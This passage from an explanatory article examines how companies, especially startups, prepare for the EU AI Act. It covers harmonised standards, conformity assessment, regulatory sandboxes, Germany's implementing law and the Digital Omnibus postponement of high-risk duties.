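That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, but the presumption of conformity depended on its citation in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the standard as applying as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. Companies can use it to extend an existing quality management system or build their first one, according to the British standards body BSI's product page, *BS EN 18286:2026*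 (2026).

The software house therefore now has a recognised standard to follow for its company procedures, but still none for data governance or risk management, which startups rated the hardest requirements in 2022. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that a company needs six to 12 months to implement a single standard. A firm that needs the full 12 months would have to start now to be ready for December 2027.

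According to the same article, large and often non-European companies dominate the standards committees, while small firms lack the resources to take part. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

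### Do missing standards force companies into outside certification?

In their 2023 study, Liebl and Klein warned that without harmonised standards, Article 43(1) would make outside certification compulsory for all high-risk systems. They feared that companies would then have to queue at the certification bodies before they could sell their products. Article 43 is much narrower than that:

- **Biometric systems in Annex III:** A provider can assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications, a substitute that the Commission can adopt. If neither exists, it needs a notified body.
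- **The other seven areas of Annex III:** Providers assess their own systems, whether or not standards exist.
- **Products under Annex I:** The procedure in the relevant product law applies. Where that law lets a manufacturer rely on standards instead of an outside assessment, the standards must also cover the AI requirements.

The warning is therefore right for biometric systems and some regulated products, but wrong for most of Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring. The Commission's 2021 draft already limited Article 43(1) to biometrics, so later changes to the law do not explain the mistake.

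Product manufacturers could still face queues, as the healthcare startup's expected wait suggests. The European Parliament and Council have allowed notified bodies that already work under the product laws to assess high-risk AI as well, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about half a year before the duties for Annex I begin. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act, and the amendment lets them use a single application where the product law has such a procedure.

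The software house doesn't need anyone outside the firm to approve its hiring program before the biscuit maker uses it, so there is no queue and costs stay down. But job applicants depend on the firm's own judgement until an authority investigates. Without a standard for data governance, the firm has to decide how much testing for bias is enough, and an authority may later disagree.

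## What does Klein ask of policymakers, and what has been done?

Klein's requests to policymakers have shifted from the content of the AI Act to how authorities apply it. In 2022, while the Act was under negotiation, he wanted lawmakers to put fewer systems in the high-risk class. By 2026 he was asking for later deadlines, better-trained authorities and restraint with fines. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, but a company unsure of its system's risk class still cannot get a binding answer. Klein made all the requests in the table together with colleagues.

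| Request | Year and document | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the high-risk criteria | 2022 survey | Partly met, through exemptions and a tighter definition of "safety component" |
| Fast, binding answers on classification from a central EU portal | 2023 study | The Commission has a service desk, but only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means |
| Trained authorities | 2023 and 2026 studies | Depends on each member state |
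| Sector-specific guidance | 2026 study | The Commission must provide it for AI in regulated products |
| Fines as a last resort | 2026 study | The Act rules out fines only inside sandboxes, under conditions |
| Later high-risk duties | 2026 study | Met |
| Later transparency duties | 2026 study | A short grace period for marking AI-generated content, now over |
| Attractive regulatory sandboxes | 2022 survey, 2025 brief | Member states have until August 2027 |

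### Fewer high-risk systems and clearer answers

In 2022, Liebl and Klein asked lawmakers to narrow the high-risk criteria until the share of affected systems came closer to the Commission's forecast of 5% to 15%. The forecast is a weak reason to change the criteria, because if the Commission underestimated how many systems are dangerous, it should correct the forecast and plan for more work. The appliedAI Institute for Europe makes a similar recommendation in its 2026 study, asking the Commission to revisit its estimate and, if necessary, adjust the funding for companies.

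A better reason is that the criteria cover harmless systems, and lawmakers have acted on it. The final Act contains the exemptions in Article 6(3). In 2026 the European Parliament and Council also tightened the definition of "safety component", because the old one risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason. An AI system now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

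Liebl and Klein requested a central portal in 2023 so that companies could quickly get the same answer in every country. Quick answers mostly require enough staff, but binding answers are harder to provide because national authorities enforce most of the Act and the courts can overrule them. An authority could make the more modest promise not to fine a company for following its written advice.

KIRR Real, a German sandbox project, offers some outside support for the request. It found that unclear rules, the number of different regulations and missing standards caused problems even for companies already working on compliance. It called for practical guides that development teams can use early on.

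In the 2026 study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe suggests guidance for particular business functions, such as human resources, and wants the Commission to explain how "intended purpose" applies to systems with many uses. It also wants market surveillance authorities to advise first, recognise good-faith efforts and use fines only as a last resort. These authorities would also have a mandate to promote AI innovation, which could make them reluctant to take a promising product off the market.

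### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an innovative AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it or putting it into use. Article 57(5) of the Act, which the German state of Hessen (2026) quotes in its final report on an AI sandbox, requires the trial to have a time limit and to follow a plan that the company and the authority agree on.

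The company and the authority first decide which questions the trial should answer. The company then tests the system in a simulation or, where the plan allows it, with real users. Meanwhile the authority advises on risks and legal requirements, and can stop the trial if a serious risk cannot be controlled. At the end the company receives written proof of what it did and a report on the results. It can use both in its conformity assessment, but they do not replace the assessment.

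A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act for breaches during the trial, but it remains liable if the system harms someone. Article 59 also allows, under strict conditions, some projects in the public interest to reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

Article 60 also lets companies test high-risk systems in the real world without joining a sandbox. The authority approves the test but does not actively take part. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended real-world testing and access to sandboxes from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026).

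Each member state must have at least one national sandbox or take part in another country's. The Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, so a startup may still find no such sandbox open in its own country.

### What startups wanted in 2022

Liebl and Klein asked the startups in their survey what they expected from a sandbox, and published a selection of the answers. Respondents wanted quick access through a simple interface, neutral management, test data, volunteer users and experts who knew their sector. One asked that authorities recommend improvements instead of imposing fines straight away. Seventy-six startups wanted additional funding to help with compliance costs.

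Several respondents doubted that the idea would work. One wrote that an AI product needs paying customers, who "exist in the real world and not in sandboxes". Another feared having to reveal how the company had solved a technical problem or put together its data.

The Act meets the request about fines, at least for companies that act in good faith. It also requires both the company and the authority to consent before anyone publishes the final report. But it does little about the lack of customers, because the trial takes place before the product goes on sale. A hospital that tests a system for free may learn whether it works, but the test gives the startup no income to pay its staff.

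### Seven conditions for a useful sandbox

Fetic, Niemeyer and Klein take a different view of what sandboxes are for in the appliedAI Institute's *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?* (2025). They argue that people misunderstand sandboxes as a way to speed up compliance or as a general support programme for startups. Their main purpose should be to help authorities and companies learn how the law applies to new technology. The policy brief sets seven conditions:

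1. Authorities and companies learn from each other.
2. The sandbox selects systems that are new, useful to society and legally unclear.
3. Authorities decide deliberately how much legal flexibility each case needs.
4. Companies get a predictable procedure and good reasons to take part.
5. Standardised reports make the findings available to others.
6. The authorities involved have clear responsibilities.
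7. Teams combine technical, legal, ethical and social expertise, with help from outside.

The authority can offer three degrees of flexibility: non-binding advice, a promise not to impose certain penalties, or a temporary exemption from a legal duty. An exemption needs a legal basis, so the brief recommends that lawmakers look for gaps and write new experimentation clauses where necessary.

The second condition would exclude most companies. The software house that sells the biscuit maker its hiring program would probably not get a place, because many similar products exist. Avisé Labs, a startup interviewed for the brief, is a much better candidate. It uses an in-ear sensor and a smartwatch to monitor patients who have moved from intensive care to an ordinary ward, and warns staff if a patient may be getting worse. The startup lacks large amounts of real-world data and struggles to find a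 hospital partner without proof that the system works. It is also unsure how to combine the AI Act with medical device law.

If a sandbox takes so few companies, its value to everyone else depends on what it publishes. Fetic, Niemeyer and Klein therefore want companies to agree to partial publication as a condition of entry, with a confidential section for sensitive information. That requirement is reasonable when the public pays for the trial, but it may deter the startups that worried about their trade secrets in 2022.

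The brief also recommends admitting companies in batches by sector or legal question, such as health first and finance later. An authority could then bring in the right experts for each batch. But a startup that doesn't fit the current batch would have to wait, and quick access was one of the main wishes in the survey.

A lead authority would coordinate the others, since a single system can fall under several laws. The brief cites a 2024 study of this problem by Philipp Hacker for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. It also raises the question of how the AI Act's cybersecurity rules fit with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, citing an interview with Katulu, which makes forecasting software for energy grids. The answer it cites is labelled "Potential Input" in the published interview, so it may be drafted text rather than the company's own words.

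The three authors compared sandboxes in Zurich, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Bulgaria. They give no figures on whether participants complied faster or at lower cost. Their conditions make up a plausible design, but the brief does not test how much each one matters.

### The Bavarian AI Act Accelerator

The Bavarian AI Act Accelerator is Klein's practical solution for the many companies that will never enter a sandbox. A small firm may be unable to employ someone who knows both machine learning and product regulation, but it can send an employee to a free or shared course.

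The project offers training and has published the code of the classification tool used in the study of 628 startups. Fetic (2026) told the Bundestag, the German parliament, in a May 2026 statement that the institute was also using the project to develop services for setting up and running sandboxes.

The ministry's figure of about 4,000 people reached does not show how many companies then classified their systems correctly or prepared usable technical documentation. Larger firms may need this help too. KIRR Real observed that AI development teams are often small and struggle with the workload whatever the company's size.

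### Germany's implementing law

Germany has to set out in a national law who enforces the AI Act there. The government's draft gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates energy and telecommunications networks. The agency would coordinate the other authorities, receive complaints and advise companies. The Bundestag's digital committee discussed the draft at a hearing on 23 March 2026.

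It would share supervision with sector authorities, the financial regulator BaFin, the state media authorities and other bodies chosen by the federal states. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Fetic (2026) expected at least a hundred market surveillance authorities to have AI-related duties. Spain and Poland had each named one authority.

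The draft therefore meets some of Klein's requests better than others. A central contact and an advisory service fit his call for practical guidance. A manufacturer that already deals with a sector authority can keep that authority as its contact, which avoids duplicate structures. But with so many authorities, two companies with similar products could get different answers, a risk that Klein and his co-authors also describe in their 2026 study.

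Fetic, speaking for the institute rather than for Klein, proposed a formal procedure for resolving such disagreements and more resources for the Bundesnetzagentur's coordination work. She also suggested standard templates and checklists for small firms. For sandboxes, she wanted a lead authority in each case and enough money for real tests as well as legal advice. These proposals closely follow the 2025 brief.

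Fetic also wanted the Bundesnetzagentur's advice evaluated after 12 months instead of three years, using measures such as response times and quality. The same statement recommended expanding existing programmes such as the Bavarian accelerator. The institute runs the accelerator, so it has an interest in that recommendation. A similar evaluation of the accelerator's results would strengthen the case for expanding it.

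### From "guessing to knowing" to a call for delay

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. Within days, the appliedAI Institute published an unsigned paper, *The race to compliance started the last weekend* (2023), welcoming the deal as a move "from guessing to knowing". The institute called the Act a stable reference and told companies that their preparations were no longer speculative. It expected the high-risk duties to begin after 24 months.

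By 2026 the institute wanted those duties to start later. In the study he co-signed, Klein supported the delay proposed in the Commission's Omnibus so that companies would have time to apply the technical standards. The study also backed delaying the transparency duties, because the code of practice on them would not be ready until summer 2026.

The two positions can be reconciled. In December 2023, companies knew roughly what the law would require, but not how to show that they had complied. The 2023 paper already described the standards as unfinished and warned of bottlenecks if authorities did not build up expertise. But the change puts companies that took the institute's advice and invested early at a disadvantage, because they have paid for work that their competitors can now postpone.

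### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

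The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the adoption, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2026:** end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content
- **2 August 2027:** deadline for national sandboxes
- **2 December 2027:** start of the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems under Annex III
- **2 August 2028:** start of the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I

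The postponement is 16 months for Annex III and a year for Annex I. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that late standards and late preparations by member states made compliance harder than expected. The institute gave much the same reason, but that does not show the institute influenced the decision.

Other changes reduce the compliance work itself. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission can add AI requirements through machinery law instead. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit duties under the Act where sector law already provides equal protection. Companies of all kinds previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms also extends to somewhat larger ones.

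### Who bears the cost of the delay?

The main objection to the delay is that job applicants, patients and borrowers must wait longer for protection. For some systems, the wait could be much longer than 16 months. If the software house launches its hiring program in October 2027, the program will no longer have to comply from the start, because the exemption for products already on the market covers it until its design changes significantly. A consumer or civil rights group could fairly call this a lasting gap in protection. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

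Lenient enforcement raises a similar problem. If the first breach brings only a warning, a firm that spends €200,000 on compliance has to compete with one that puts off that spending until the authority contacts it.

Klein's work offers a reply to both objections. Without standards, companies may spend heavily on measures that an authority later rejects, and authorities without trained staff cannot protect applicants well. Data protection and other laws still apply in the meantime. His request on fines covers companies that make an honest effort and follow guidance, so it would not excuse a provider that had done nothing. An authority could check a provider's effort by asking for its risk assessment and test records.

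This reply is convincing for data governance, which still has no harmonised standard. It is weaker for logging, human oversight and technical documentation, which startups considered manageable in 2022. Lawmakers could have introduced those duties first and postponed the harder ones. That would have given applicants some protection sooner but made the timetable more complicated.

The new dates are also fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the remaining standards are ready.
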